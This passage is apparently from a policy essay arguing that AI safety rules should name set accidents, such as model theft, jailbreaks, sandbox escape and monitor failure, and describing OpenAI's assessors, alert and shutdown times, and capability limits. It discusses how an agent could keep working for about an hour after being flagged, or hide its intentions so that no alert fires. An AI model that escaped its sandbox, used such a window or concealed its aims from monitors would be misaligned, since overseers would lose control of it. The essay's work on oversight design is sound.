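A first list of accidents for AI could be short. It might include thieves copying the model, a user getting past its refusals, an agent escaping from its sandbox during a test, and the monitoring system failing in the middle of a long task. The rules would also have to set the main assumptions about each accident, as they do for a large pipe break, so that a company could not keep assuming a milder accident until its model passed.

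Someone other than the developer should choose these accidents. Each company now largely writes its own thresholds, runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted Congress to pass mandatory rules based on capability. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Common standards would reduce the competitive pressure that Anthropic cited, but a body run by the companies would still let them choose which accidents to prepare for.

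Outsiders would also need enough access to check the work. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at the company for four months to investigate whether its models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they will get less access than employees, although Altman had promised them the same.

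A company also needs to know what counts as passing, and an inspector cannot measure compliance with "sufficiently minimize." A better limit could be based on OpenAI's own response times. In August it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitoring system flagging a concern. Staff then had another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. By November OpenAI could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. At these speeds, an agent could keep working for about an hour after the system first flagged a concern.

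Testers could assume that the sandbox has failed and measure how much a model can do in that hour against a realistic copy of the internet. If the model broke into another company's system after 40 minutes, the design would fail the test, and the developer would have to respond faster or restrict the model further. Nobody would have to estimate how often sandboxes fail. The test would not cover a model that hid its intentions and never triggered an alert, so the list would need a separate case for that.

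In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The main measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and that laboratories' figures are hard to compare. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own figures. A shared limit would be of little use if each laboratory measured perplexity in its own way and no one else could check the results. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

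The list would also have to change faster than reactor rules do. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reconsiders its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months and its framework at least once a year. Astra went from "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days. The list should therefore also be reviewed after any serious incident and whenever a model gets full marks on a test or shows a new ability that the list does not cover.

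Frequent revision is also risky, because a company may be tempted to change a limit just as its next model is about to exceed it. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra had approached the Critical threshold. Such a rewrite could make the rules stricter or weaker. Developers could be allowed to tighten a limit immediately but required to get outside reviewers' approval before loosening one.
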